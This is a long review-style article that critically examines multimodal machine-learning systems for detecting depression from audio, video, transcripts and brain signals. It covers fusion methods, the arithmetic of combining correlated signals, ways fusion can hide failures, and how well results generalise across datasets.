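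Bloggers in D-Vlog choose their own subjects, and many talk openly about depression. Zhu and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing explicit depression terms from the transcripts while leaving the audio and video unchanged. The full system's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 90.2%. When they removed whole sentences containing those terms, accuracy fell to 86.9%, and the share of depressed people the system identified fell from 94% to 83%.

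Explicit terms therefore explain only part of the result. But someone can describe exhaustion, therapy or a bad month without using any listed term, so the remaining text may still have contained plenty of disclosure.

How each dataset labels depression may affect which signal does best. DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC use self-report labels, and a transcript of someone describing their own feelings is close to the same kind of evidence. D-Vlog's labels may depend partly on what the bloggers say in the videos. In C-MIND, the psychiatrists could take slow speech or a lack of expression into account, which may be part of why audio and video do well there.

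**Recording conditions.** C-MIND recorded speakers in a quiet room with a microphone at a fixed, close distance, which suits acoustic measurement sets such as eGeMAPS. Video bloggers' cameras, microphones, backgrounds and recording quality vary, which adds noise to the audio and video, but speech-recognition software can often still produce a usable transcript. The value of visual cues varies even among video blogs. Fu and colleagues found that a downward head posture and limited head movement both separated depressed from non-depressed people better in D-Vlog than in LMVD, another set of video blogs.

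Another Chinese dataset, CMDC, helps narrow down these explanations. Like C-MIND, it uses clinical diagnoses for its patients, but its interview was designed for depression screening. Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a text-only system with an F1 score of about 0.95 on CMDC, using different people in the training and test sets. Part of that score may come from peculiarities of the dataset, which has only 78 people. Still, the result shows that Chinese speech and clinical diagnoses don't make transcripts uninformative on their own, so the choice of questions remains the best explanation.

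Nobody has yet changed the questions while keeping the people, label and equipment the same. Researchers could do this by adding one question about mood and sleep to C-MIND's ten tests and checking whether the transcript then does as well as the voice.

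## When does combining signals improve the prediction?

A second signal can improve the prediction if it corrects some of the first one's errors. For example, slow speech may point to depression in a patient who says little about feeling low, and a transcript may do so when a patient speaks at a normal rate but describes months of hopelessness. But every extra signal adds noise, and the classifier has to learn how much weight to give it from the same hundred or so people. Adding signals clearly improved prediction in some published studies and clearly worsened it in others.

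### Three ways to combine signals

Fusion methods differ in the stage at which the signals meet. With audio and video, the basic designs are:

- Early fusion: audio features + video features → one classifier → prediction
- Intermediate fusion: audio features → network A; video features → network B; internal numbers of A + B → shared layers → prediction
- Late fusion: audio features → classifier A → score; video features → classifier B → score; weighted average of the scores → prediction

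*Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) points out that many systems mix these designs. The survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) describes research that tried early and late fusion on the same features.

Early fusion is simple, but it makes overfitting more likely and lets a large feature set outweigh a small one. Joining Chen and colleagues' standard features for C-MIND gives 6,449 numbers per person, of which only 88 describe the voice. The voice would have very little effect on the result of a method such as k-NN, which compares people on all the numbers at once.

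*Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* sorted people into five levels of PHQ-8 severity. Logistic regression, which gives every feature a weight and adds up the results, was right 75.8% of the time from audio. Adding facial features cut that to 45.8%, slightly less than it would have scored by putting everyone in the lowest level. The facial features were useless on their own here, and there were twice as many of them as audio features. A classifier built from decision trees, which can leave useless features out, was right 82.8% of the time without the facial features and 83.0% with them.

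Intermediate fusion can in principle learn how signals change each other's meaning, for instance that "I'm fine" means something different after a long hesitation. It usually relies on cross-attention, which weights the moments in one signal by their relevance to each moment in another. Learning these weights takes many examples. In *SIGMA*, trained on 163 interviews, the cross-attention ended up giving every utterance the same weight, so it only averaged them. Replacing it with attention within each signal barely changed accuracy.

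Cross-attention cannot synchronise signals that were recorded at different times. *Multimodal transformer for depression detection based on EEG and interview data* (Esmi, Shahbahrami and colleagues, 2026) uses it to synchronise EEG with interview audio, and one of the paper's datasets is MODMA. But MODMA's EEG was recorded while participants rested or looked at faces, not during their interviews.

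Late fusion requires the least learning to combine signals, because each classifier is trained separately and only the weights remain to be set. It can't learn interactions between signals, such as "I'm fine" said hesitantly, and even a few weights are hard to choose on a small sample. *TRI-DEP* (Nurfidausi, Mancini and Torroni, 2025) used only three or four people in each validation set, so one error changed validation accuracy by at least 25 percentage points.

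Papers also use the terms loosely. The five-level severity study calls its method late fusion, although it joins the features before classifying them.

### How much can a second signal add?

Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much combining two signals should improve the prediction. Suppose each person gets one score from audio and one from video, and people are divided into those with depression and those without. Within each group, both scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is r. The depressed group's average is higher by d on both scores.

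Adding the scores doubles the gap between the groups to 2d. The variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2r, so its standard deviation is √(2 + 2r). Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the new separation:

combined separation = 2d / √(2 + 2r) = d√(2 / (1 + r))

A separation of d corresponds to an AUC of Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. With d = 1, each score alone has an AUC of 0.76, and the combination performs as follows.

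| Correlation r | Combined separation | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 1.03 | 0.77 |

Adding signals improves the prediction less when their scores are correlated. Four equally good scores with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair would reach an AUC of 0.81. Adding more such scores could not raise the AUC above 0.84, which two uncorrelated scores of the same quality would reach.

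A weaker second score helps even less. If its separation is only 0.5, a plain average raises the AUC from 0.76 to 0.77 when r is 0, and lowers it to 0.73 when r is 0.5. When r is 0.5, the best weighting gives the weaker score zero weight. This may be why Ishikawa and Duke's language model ranked people less accurately when they combined it with their weaker embedding classifier.

The formula assumes bell curves of equal width, the same correlation in both groups, and weights that are known in advance. *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis* tests methods of estimating the best weights, using a related model in which two markers follow a joint bell curve in each group. When the sample is small, errors in the estimated weights can remove much of the gain shown in the table.

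In depression, r is unlikely to be zero. Slow speech changes the sound of the voice, the movement of the mouth and the number of words in the transcript, so a slow talker who isn't depressed may look depressed on all three. Severity also raises r among patients, since the most severely ill probably stand out on every signal and the mildest on none. Researchers can measure r by correlating the scores separately among patients and among controls. Tao and colleagues' brain comparison mixed the two groups, which is a problem because mixing can make r look higher than it is. In the example above, mixing groups of the same size would turn an r of 0 into 0.2.

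### Combining signals in C-MIND

C-MIND has all four signals for every participant, so it is well suited to testing whether combining them improves prediction. Chen and colleagues joined the features for every possible combination of signals and pooled the three tasks. The table gives macro-F1 in per cent.

| Signals | Standard features | Large-model features |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 73.0 | 75.4 |
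| Video | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| Transcript | 68.2 | 66.1 |
| fNIRS | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Audio + video | 74.5 | 67.5 |
| Audio + fNIRS | 68.8 | 77.3 |
| Audio + transcript | 68.5 | 70.4 |
| Video + transcript | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| Transcript + fNIRS | 65.7 | 72.5 |
| Video + fNIRS | 74.5 | 76.4 |
| Audio + video + fNIRS | 75.4 | 80.4 |
| Audio + video + transcript | 75.4 | 71.1 |
| Audio + transcript + fNIRS | 71.5 | 78.4 |
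| Video + transcript + fNIRS | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| All four | 76.5 | 79.4 |

In Chen and colleagues' table, 14 of the 22 combinations scored higher than the best of their component signals and eight scored lower, although they call the benefit of fusion "a clear and consistent finding". The highest score was 80.36, for audio, video and fNIRS with large-model features, compared with 77.30 for video alone. In a test set of 34 people, that three-point difference is one more person classified correctly.

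The most surprising result is that audio plus video with large-model features scored 67.53, well below either signal alone. The standard deviation across runs was only 0.24, so one unlucky training run doesn't explain the low score. The two signals together have 12,288 features, which could have led to overfitting, but overfitting can't easily explain why adding fNIRS, a weak signal with 630 more features, then raised the score by 13 points.

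A labelling mistake is another possibility. With the standard features, every combination that includes video scores higher than every one that doesn't. The large-model column would show the same pattern if the labels "audio + video" and "audio + fNIRS" were swapped, along with "audio + video + transcript" and "audio + transcript + fNIRS". This is only a guess, but two of the standard-feature results are also oddly identical to the second decimal place, including their standard deviations. Even if the guess is right, audio plus video would score 77.27, so adding audio to video would still not improve the score.

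The single-signal scores used for comparison were also low. The audio score of 73.0 is close to the LSTM's average of 70.8 with eGeMAPS features on the separate tasks, where it was the worst of the six classifiers every time. The other five averaged 85.4, and 13 of their 15 scores, each from one task and one signal, were higher than the best combination in the table. For these 34 people, changing the classifier would therefore have improved accuracy more than adding signals did.

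Combining tasks also gave small gains. With standard features, the interview scored 73.5, verbal fluency 70.3 and picture description 68.5, while all three together scored 76.5. With large-model features, the best single task scored 78.2 and all three together scored 79.4. But with standard features, adding only verbal fluency to the interview lowered the score from 73.5 to 72.4.

The language models showed a similar pattern. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 50.5 with only the interview transcripts to 55.7 when verbal fluency was added, a difference of about two people out of 33.

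### Where do the gains in other studies come from?

Researchers usually test whether combining signals helps by removing one signal and measuring how much accuracy falls, which is called an ablation. The table compares the best single signal with the full combination in four studies. The concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) measures how closely predicted severity scores match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match.

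| Study | Tested on | Measure | Best single signal | All signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis* | 405 records, DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC | Accuracy, five levels | Text, 0.862 | 0.852 |
| *SIGMA* | 56 people, E-DAIC | CCC | Text, 0.746 | 0.762 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 885 video blogs, D-Vlog | Accuracy | Text, 0.896 | 0.924 |
| Nurfidausi and colleagues | 38 people, MODMA | Macro-F1 | Speech, 0.809 | 0.864 |

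In the five-level severity study, fusion performed about as well as text alone. The confidence intervals overlap almost completely (0.830 to 0.896 for text and 0.820 to 0.886 for all three signals), and removing audio from the full system raised accuracy slightly. Fusion did better when the researchers converted the predictions into severity scores, with a CCC of 0.761 against 0.732. All these figures may be too high, because the study pooled DAIC-WOZ with E-DAIC, an extension of it that has only 275 people, and this may have put some people in both the training and the test data.

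*SIGMA* has a cleaner design because it uses the official test set and five training runs. Its gain of 0.016 is smaller than the variation between runs of the text model (a standard deviation of 0.039), and one of the two error measures was slightly worse with all three signals. Audio and video had almost no predictive value on their own, with CCCs of 0.002 and 0.016. Training of the three-signal model also started from the finished text model, so the extra training may explain the small gain.

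The same paper shows how audio and video can seem useful when they aren't. Researchers usually pad short interviews with zeros so that all inputs have the same length. If the network also processes the padding, its predictions can depend on the interview's length, which is weakly related to depression in E-DAIC. Audio-only and video-only models with this flaw reached a CCC of about 0.2. A combined system with the same flaw could improve because of interview length, and its developers might wrongly attribute the improvement to the voice or face.

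An added input is sometimes another version of the transcript. In *Dynamic Summary Generation for Interpretable Multimodal Depression Detection*, the CCC on E-DAIC rose from 0.577 with text to 0.717 with text, audio, video and a transcript summary written by OpenAI's o3 model. But o3 had a CCC of 0.698 when it estimated the scores directly, without training on the dataset. A stronger language model reading the transcript could therefore have provided most of the improvement. *SIGMA*, which used only text, later outperformed the full system.

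The D-Vlog gain has a similar explanation. After Zhu and colleagues' system weighed the text against the audio and video, its accuracy was 89.60%, the same as with text alone. Accuracy rose to 92.43% after a final step that reanalyzed the transcript of everyone the model had classified as low risk, which corrected 35 errors and introduced ten. Combining audio and video without text did help, though, giving an accuracy of 63.8%, higher than either alone.

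Nurfidausi and colleagues report the largest gain in the table, from adding text and EEG to speech. They kept each person's recordings in one fold and combined the predictions with a weighted average. Speech and text were about equally good (0.809 and 0.784), the case where the formula predicts a worthwhile gain, and together they reached 0.839.

EEG added little, if anything. It scored 0.446 alone, and the best weighting gave it 5% of the total. At that weight, it could change the decision only for people whose combined speech and text score was between about 0.47 and 0.53. The relative weights of speech and text had also changed, which could explain the improvement. With a different late fusion formula, speech and text alone reached 0.863, practically the same as all three signals. Giving each signal an equal vote produced no gain (0.800).

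None of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant. They argue that the improvements support fusion because they consistently point in the same direction, but all the comparisons use the same 38 people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies would be. The researchers could also choose from 231 ways to divide the weight among three signals in steps of 5%, and the best result from so many options tends to look better than it is.

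Conversational timing makes a more convincing case for adding a second signal. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* (2026), 24 measures of timing predicted depression as well as 1,024 text features from a large language network, each with a macro-F1 of 0.631 on the test set. Combining the two sets of predictions (late fusion) raised the score to 0.669. Acoustic features scored 0.545, and no combination that included them did better than the best single signal. Text and timing may improve the prediction together because they lead to errors on different people, since a transcript without time stamps doesn't record pauses.

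*DASWeave* (2026) screens for depression, anxiety and stress, and has a relatively large validation set of 600 people. Its mean F1 was 0.604, which fell to 0.560 without the part that reads all of a person's answers together and to 0.576 without summary statistics of the person's behaviour. The behavioural statistics therefore seem to add something that the language doesn't provide, although the comparison comes from a single training run.

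### Was the single signal given a fair chance?

A combination of signals can look good because the single-signal model it is compared with is weak. On the DAIC-WOZ development set, *It Hears, It Sees too* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.564 from text, 0.720 after adding audio and 0.789 after adding video. These are the largest gains in any of these studies. But on the same 35 interviews, Burdisso and colleagues' keyword-like model had a macro-F1 of 0.85 using only the participants' words. The two papers may not calculate F1 in the same way, but 0.564 is clearly far below what a text-only model can achieve.

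Removing a signal can also disable other parts of a system. In *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* (2026), removing speech or text also disables the cross-attention between them and another layer that depends on it. The single-signal versions are therefore smaller networks that also receive less information, and the paper acknowledges that both changes contribute to the performance gap. A fairer test would replace the missing parts with others of the same size, as *SIGMA* did.

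Other papers don't report results for single signals. *CAF-Mamba* (2026), a system for video blogs, reports that using all its inputs raised precision by 4.03% over the best pair. This result supports adding a third input but doesn't show whether one good signal would have been enough.

To show that combining signals improves prediction for new people, a study must also test each signal alone on those people. In *Deep learning-based detection of depression by fusing auditory, visual and textual clues* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot asked 152 patients and 118 controls about their symptoms. The three-signal model had an AUC of 0.999 and did better than any one or two signals. On 100 people from another region, its AUC was 0.978, and every combination of signals did worse than before.

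Those scores are impressive, but fusion had little room to improve on the single signals. The group sizes match those of the Beijing study, in which patients talked to a chatbot about three times as long as controls did. If these are the same recordings, that difference could let almost any signal separate the groups. Showing that the benefit of fusion carries over would require comparing its score of 0.978 with the best single signal's score on the same 100 people.

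### When is a gain likely?

Combining signals is most likely to help when they are of similar quality and make errors for different reasons. Words and conversational timing meet both conditions, and speech and text in MODMA may too. Audio features and mouth movements meet them less well, because both depend on how fast someone talks. When one signal is much better than the rest, as text is in E-DAIC, improving how the system processes that signal has usually improved the prediction more than adding another.

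The sample also has to be large enough for the classifier to learn the combination and for the researchers to detect the benefit. Suppose a second signal corrects five errors in every 100 people and causes two new ones. A study would need about 600 test participants for an 80% chance of finding that three-percentage-point gain statistically significant. *DASWeave* had that many. In C-MIND's test set of 34, the expected gain would be one more person classified correctly.

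Finally, the combination should be compared with the best single signal, after trying as many classifiers and settings on that signal as on the combination. An obvious next experiment of this kind on C-MIND would combine the dataset's most promising pair, eGeMAPS for audio and Qwen2.5-VL for video. These are its two strongest sets of features, and they are similar in quality and describe different things, but Chen and colleagues combined eGeMAPS only with OpenFace video and Qwen2.5-VL only with Qwen2-Audio.

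## How can combining signals hide a failure?

A combined system gives one answer per person, and researchers usually summarize those answers in one average score. Both the answers and the score can look normal when part of the system has stopped working or never worked. This can happen in at least five ways, and measuring accuracy on complete recordings reveals none of them. Several of the most useful experiments come from outside depression research, so their exact numbers may not apply to depression assessment.

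### One signal does all the work

A neural network learns fastest from whichever signal predicts the labels most easily. Once it can predict most of the training labels from that signal, few errors remain for it to learn from, so training barely changes the parts of the network that process the other signals. Koutoupis, Zervou and colleagues (2025) call this modality competition in *The More, the Merrier* and give the example of strong visual cues overshadowing weaker sounds.

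A large feature set can also outweigh a small one when a classifier receives both. *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?* avoided this by combining probabilities instead of features, and the weights that worked best on the development set showed how much each signal contributed.

A system that combines several signals can be accurate while relying on only one. A clinic may then wrongly believe that the camera and microphone provide a check on what patients say, when audio and video have almost no effect on the result. *SIGMA*'s predictions, for example, hardly changed when the researchers shuffled audio or video between recordings. Its three versions that combined text with other signals differed by only 0.004 in CCC, far less than the variation between training runs.

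Shuffling is also the best test for this problem. Researchers give each test participant somebody else's audio, keep the other signals unchanged and count how many decisions change. Counting decisions is safer than measuring accuracy, because new errors and new correct answers can cancel out. The test shows whether the system uses a signal, but not whether the signal contains anything useful. Checking for useful information requires a second model trained on that signal alone.

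Some comparisons can't show whether a system benefits from combining signals. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* reports that combining signals raised macro-F1 by 0.31 and AUC by 0.44 over the weakest single signal. A system that used only its strongest signal could also show a large gain over the weakest one.

### A signal fails while the system is in use

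Suppose a system is right 80% of the time with good recordings and 60% of the time with bad audio, and one session in ten has bad audio. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%. Few people would notice a two-point drop, but one patient in ten gets a result that is not much better than a coin toss and looks the same as everyone else's.

Missing data can also mislead a model. Software often fills the gap with zeros, and a zero for a facial action unit means that the muscle isn't moving. A covered camera could therefore look like an expressionless face, and a dead microphone like a very long pause. A model may have learned to associate both with depression. Failures can also spread from one signal to another. If software makes the transcript from the recording, a bad microphone damages the transcript as well as the audio.

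The most relevant depression experiment is in *Towards Stable Cross-Domain Depression Recognition under Missing Modalities* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which trained one system on five datasets and tested it with different signals available. In this system, a language model receives the transcript and a compressed version of the audio and video, and must answer whether the person is depressed. Its instructions allow only "Yes" or "No", so the answer can't show that a signal was missing.

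On DAIC-WOZ, the published accuracy, precision and recall imply these counts:

| Signals available | Correct | Depressed people flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 33 of 46 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 36 |
| Text and audio | 38 of 46 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 36 |
| Text and video | 35 of 44 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 34 |
| All three | 36 of 44 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 34 |

With all three signals, the system was right 82% of the time, compared with 72% for text alone, but it missed eight of the ten depressed people. Labelling everyone "not depressed" would have been right 77% of the time. Chen, Tan and colleagues suggest that video added noise because many of the interview questions, such as where the person grew up, have nothing to do with depression.

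The share of people flagged also rose from 5% with all three signals to 33% with text alone. A clinic that lost its audio and video but kept the transcripts could therefore see a sudden rise in apparent depression without any change in its patients. These counts involve only ten depressed people, so the exact percentages are very uncertain.

A model that loses a signal can also perform worse than one trained without it. Sui, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026), using tasks that combine text with images, none of them about depression. They trained some models on both inputs and others only on text, then tested both kinds on text alone. Across nine model designs and three datasets, the models trained on both inputs did worse in all 27 comparisons.

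The largest gap came from a task in which models judge whether a sentence is true of a picture. A model that used cross-attention had an F1 score of 86.6 with both the sentence and the picture, and 66.4 with the sentence alone. A model trained only on text scored 81.9. Losing the information in the picture therefore explains only about five of the 20 points lost. The cross-attention model lost the other 15 because it had learned to depend on the picture.

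That was an extreme case. On average, removing the image reduced performance by 4.7 points, and about 3.3 of those points came from this dependence. The median loss from dependence was only 1.4 points, and some of the smallest differences could be due to chance. Still, a depression system that uses cross-attention between the voice and the transcript could have the same weakness.

*MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on physiological recordings such as heart traces, sleep recordings and intensive-care data. The researchers trained six models on nine datasets, in 810 runs, and removed either whole channels or stretches of time within a channel. Losing whole channels reduced performance more on seven of the nine datasets.

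Their results also show why AUC alone is a poor way to detect failures. When one model lost half of each signal in a sleep dataset, its AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.893, while its macro-F1 fell from 0.698 to 0.443. It could still rank the recordings fairly well, but many of its decisions were wrong. Performance could fall further in a real failure, because the training data in the main experiment had the same kinds of gaps as the test data.

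Accuracy can be just as misleading. In *Senti-iFusion*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested models that judge whether people in online film reviews sound positive or negative. When 90% of the test clips were missing at least one signal, the Self-MM model labelled most clips as weakly negative, which gave it what they call "deceptively high accuracy".

This is even clearer in the same study's audio-only results, where two other models' scores match what they would get by giving every clip the same answer. One apparently labelled every clip negative and was right 57.8% of the time, while the other labelled every clip positive and was right 42.2% of the time. Neither had learned anything usable from the audio, but the first looks better because more clips were negative. The same could happen with unbalanced depression datasets such as E-DAIC.

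To find these failures, researchers should test a finished system with each signal removed from the recordings, then with that signal degraded in stages, for example by adding noise or covering part of the face. They should report accuracy for each group, the share of people flagged and the system's confidence. The usual ablation doesn't do this, because researchers retrain the system without the missing signal. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis across Depression and Post-traumatic Stress Disorders* says its system offers "graceful degradation", but it cites a comparison of models trained separately on each combination of signals.

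Removing a signal without retraining is a useful practical test, but it can exaggerate how informative the signal was. *It Hears, It Sees too* describes a system built on an audio language model and suggests that removing the audio may disrupt how the system relates the other signals to each other.

### The signals make the same mistake

Agreement between signals is less reassuring when the detectors make the same errors. If three detectors are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same errors, the vote is right only 80% of the time.

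The effect on confidence is bigger. Suppose half the people tested are depressed and all three detectors flag someone. If the detectors' errors are independent, the probability that this person is depressed is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 98%. If the errors are shared, it is 80%. A system that treats the signals as independent would report 98% in both cases.

Sleepiness could easily cause shared errors. A tired person may speak slowly, give short answers and have a less expressive face, so audio, text and video could all point to depression. Sedatives could have the same effects and may also weaken the fNIRS response. The recording site is another possible cause. If patients come from a hospital and controls from a university, the microphone, lighting and interviewer may all differ between the groups.

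Adding more signals can't remove an error they all share. If something like sleepiness makes every detector wrong for the same 10% of people, and independent errors bring each detector's total error rate up to 20%, a majority vote among three detectors is right 87% of the time. Adding more detectors could not raise that above 90%.

Depression research provides mostly indirect evidence of how combining signals can hide a failure. In C-MIND, for example, differences in recording length could have affected nearly all the features.

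Researchers can check for hidden failures by counting the people who are misclassified from every signal. Three detectors with 80% accuracy and independent errors should all be wrong for only 0.8% of people. If the real figure is 5%, a shared factor is probably causing errors in all three, and researchers can look for it by comparing those people's medication, sleep and recording site with everyone else's. This check needs hundreds of participants, because independent errors would produce an average of fewer than one such person in a test set of 38.

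A more direct test is to record people who have the suspected confound but not depression, such as sleep-clinic patients or people who take sedatives for another reason. If the models based on voice, face and words all classify these people as depressed, all three are detecting the same confound.

### Stable scores look like reliable ones

Researchers often report how much a model's score varies between training runs, but the runs normally use the same people, as in C-MIND. An accuracy of 80% on 34 people has a standard error of about seven percentage points, even if every training run gives identical answers. The variation between runs also doesn't measure how the score would change with a new microphone, in a noisy room or at another hospital.

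A system's score can also be stable because the system performs badly. For example, one that always gives the same answer gets the same score in every run. C-MIND's score for audio plus video was surprisingly low and barely changed between runs.

Tests on different groups of people from one dataset are better, but researchers can still misread the spread of the results. *Tri-Modal Severity Fused Diagnosis* reports that the error in predicting severity varied across parts of its dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.07 for text, 0.11 for video and 0.14 for audio. The paper says this suggests "stable predictive capacity", and that the combined system's even narrower spread confirms that the system is robust to differences between individuals.

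By that standard, video is more robust than audio, even though the video classifier put only 41% of people at the right level of severity, fewer than it would have by putting everyone at the lowest level. The narrow spread for video shows only that its errors were of a similar size each time.

Nurfidausi and colleagues also highlight the low variation of their speech and text combination (a standard deviation of 0.059), but this can't show how the system would perform on people outside their small sample. Researchers could expose false stability by changing what the system is supposed to withstand, whether the people, the equipment or the room, and reporting how far the score falls as well as how much it varies.

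### A contradiction disappears into the average

A patient might say cheerful things in a flat voice. If the text classifier gives a 0.2 probability of depression and the audio classifier gives 0.8, the average is 0.5. Another patient might get 0.5 from both classifiers because neither signal is informative. Both patients get the same result, although the first may be hiding symptoms and the second is hard to assess. If text has 70% of the weight, the first patient's score falls to 0.38 and the system classifies them as not depressed.

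Early and intermediate fusion can hide the conflict even more completely because they don't produce separate scores. Chen, Tan and colleagues pass audio and video through a shared layer, partly because the two often reflect the same emotional state. That assumption is reasonable for most people but wrong for someone who smiles while sounding exhausted.

In a comparison by Chen, Tan and colleagues on DAIC-WOZ, a version with separate layers for audio and video had a macro-F1 of 0.672, against 0.614 for the shared design. The published figures imply that the version with separate layers found four of the ten depressed people and raised three false alarms, while the shared design found two and raised none. Chen, Tan and colleagues suggest that stronger fusion may have mixed useful cues with noisy ones, but this is only a possibility because the designs differed by just two detected patients.

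When signals conflict, a system can also follow the wrong one. The same researchers tested Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, on D-Vlog recordings. Its F1 score was 0.90 with transcripts alone, but adding the audio lowered it to 0.61. GPT-4o's score on the same recordings barely changed (0.92 to 0.91), so the audio can't fully explain Gemini's drop.

Zhu and colleagues designed their system to handle contradictions between signals explicitly, using audio and video evidence to support, qualify or challenge its reading of the text. The idea is sensible, but the step that weighed the signals against each other did no better than text alone.

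The right test is to score the system separately on people whose signals disagree, for example those whose text and audio probabilities differ by more than 0.5. Researchers can also create contradictions by pairing a depressed person's voice with a healthy person's transcript. Such a pair has no correct diagnosis, but if the system is as confident as it is with matching signals, its confidence doesn't reflect the conflict. None of the depression studies here seems to have published results from either test.

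### When does a combined system cope with a lost signal?

Supporters of fusion argue that it should make a system more reliable, because the system can use the remaining signals when one fails. There is some evidence for this from Chen, Tan and colleagues, who compared their general system with specialised versions, each trained on one dataset and one combination of signals. In the eight comparisons that left out audio, video or both, the general system did better in five and tied in three.

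This seems to contradict the results of Sui and colleagues, but Chen, Tan and colleagues trained the general system on five datasets and each specialised version on only one, so the extra data may have made up for any harm from the missing signals. Their system also skips its audio-video fusion step when audio or video is missing, which avoids feeding blanks into that step.

Every test included the text, which is usually the strongest signal in these datasets. Where text was weaker, removing the other signals reduced accuracy more. On AVEC 2014, the system classified 35 of 50 recordings correctly with all three signals, 30 of 50 without audio, and 26 of 49 with text alone, about the same as guessing.

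Even on D-Vlog, it is unclear how much performance drops without audio. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.968 for text and video in one table and 0.916 in another, though it describes both as results for the same system. Depending on which score is right, losing the audio lowers F1 by either about 0.005 or nearly 0.06.

Training on several signals can improve how a model handles one of them. Koutoupis and colleagues trained a model to recognise digits from images and sounds, using a method that compares each signal with the others singly and in pairs. Given only the image, the model was right 64.6% of the time, against 63.0% for a model trained without the sounds. But given only the sound, it did slightly worse than its counterpart (39.7% against 41.1%).

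Missing signals reduce performance least when the signals largely repeat each other. Zheng and colleagues removed an average of half the channels from 12-lead heart recordings, in which every lead picks up the same heartbeat from a different angle. AUC fell by an average of 0.006 to 0.061, depending on the model family. The loss was larger for every family, between 0.041 and 0.072, in an intensive-care dataset that combined measurements over time with images, heart traces and text.

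The more new information a signal adds to a depression assessment, the harder it is for the other signals to replace it if it fails. The combination that is most accurate when every signal works may therefore not be the one that loses the least accuracy when a microphone breaks.

### What can developers do about it?

Developers can hide a signal at random during training so that the system learns to work without it. Sui and colleagues tried a version of this, training the model on complete examples and on the same examples without the picture. The cross-attention model, whose text-only score had dropped to 66.4, then scored 13.6 points higher on text alone and 0.9 points lower with both inputs. Its text-only score was still about two points below that of the model trained only on text.

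In two other designs, the method recovered 2.2 of the 2.4 points lost in one and 4.4 of the 6.9 lost in the other. It may be simpler to keep a separate text-only model and switch to it when the other signals fail.

The benefit of hiding inputs during training may also depend on how much is hidden. One model in the *MuteBench* experiments, trained with up to 40% of its inputs hidden, had an AUC of 0.956 on complete recordings from wearable sensors. This fell to 0.931 with a fifth of the channels missing and to 0.864 with half missing. Training with signals completely hidden also doesn't prepare a system for signals that are present but degraded.

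Zheng and colleagues used a generative model to reconstruct missing parts of heart recordings. This raised average AUC by up to 0.038 when a lead had short gaps, but lowered AUC by 0.006 to 0.028 when whole leads were missing. The model worked on one lead at a time, so it had no data from which to reconstruct an absent lead. A method that used the other leads might do better. In depression assessment, though, a facial expression guessed from the voice would not be new evidence about the patient.

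A system can check the quality of each signal. Li, Xu and colleagues trained part of their system to estimate how complete each signal is. If they had erased 60% of the audio, the correct estimate was 0.4. The system then gives more weight to the most complete signals. In a test with heavy data loss, it judged 67.8% of film-review clips correctly, about four clips more than the best earlier model (67.2%).

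These estimates measure how much is missing, so they may not detect noise, such as a loud fan, in a complete recording. They also can't replace a lost signal. Without any words, the system's accuracy was 59.3%, barely above the 57.8% it would have scored by labelling every sample negative.

One safeguard is to show a separate score for each signal. A clinician who sees 0.2 for text and 0.8 for voice can notice the contradiction and ask another question. But a separate score is useful only if the signal works alone. A face score from the 41% classifier would distract the clinician, and three matching scores could give false reassurance if sleepiness caused all three.

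A system is well calibrated if, among people given a 70% probability of depression, about 70% are depressed. Calibration on complete recordings may not hold when a signal is missing, as the jump in the share of people flagged on DAIC-WOZ from 5% to 33% suggests. Developers would need to check the probabilities, and perhaps set a new threshold, for every combination of signals they allow. Four signals have 15 possible combinations, counting each signal alone, and a test set with ten depressed people is too small to calibrate even one.

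If the system in the earlier example declined to assess the tenth of sessions with bad audio, its accuracy on the rest would be 80%. The people it turned away would still need an assessment, so developers should report how many people their system turns away and whether they tend to be more severely depressed than the people it assesses.

Giving no result whenever signals disagree can raise accuracy a lot, but it can leave many people without an assessment. Two detectors that are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors would disagree about 32% of people, and would be right 94% of the time when they agreed. But if they made exactly the same errors, they would never disagree, so the system would give everyone a result with 80% accuracy.

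## Do the results hold for people recorded elsewhere?

Most depression models are tested on people recorded in the same way as the people in their training data. A clinic would use a model on people recorded with a different microphone, asked different questions and perhaps speaking a different language. The easiest test uses new people from the same dataset. A harder test uses another dataset in the same language, and the hardest uses another dataset with a different language or task.

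### New people from the same dataset

Of the 68 voice studies that Uy and colleagues reviewed, 60 used only cross-validation or resampling within their own data, which is the easiest test.

Some papers use terms that suggest a harder test than the one they report. *Multimodal Domain Generalization for Depression Detection* reports 93.2% accuracy on ANDROIDS, but it treats each speaker as a separate "domain", so generalising to a new domain means only that the model works on a new speaker from the same Italian dataset. Chen, Tan and colleagues call their system "cross-domain", but they trained it on all five datasets they tested it on.

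Ishikawa and Duke combined text embeddings with a language model's estimate and reached a macro-F1 of 0.723 on E-DAIC. They used a strict version of the easiest test, leaving out one person at a time, and know of no higher score under this procedure. The system identified 54 of 86 depressed people (63%) and correctly classified 155 of the 189 others as not depressed (82%).

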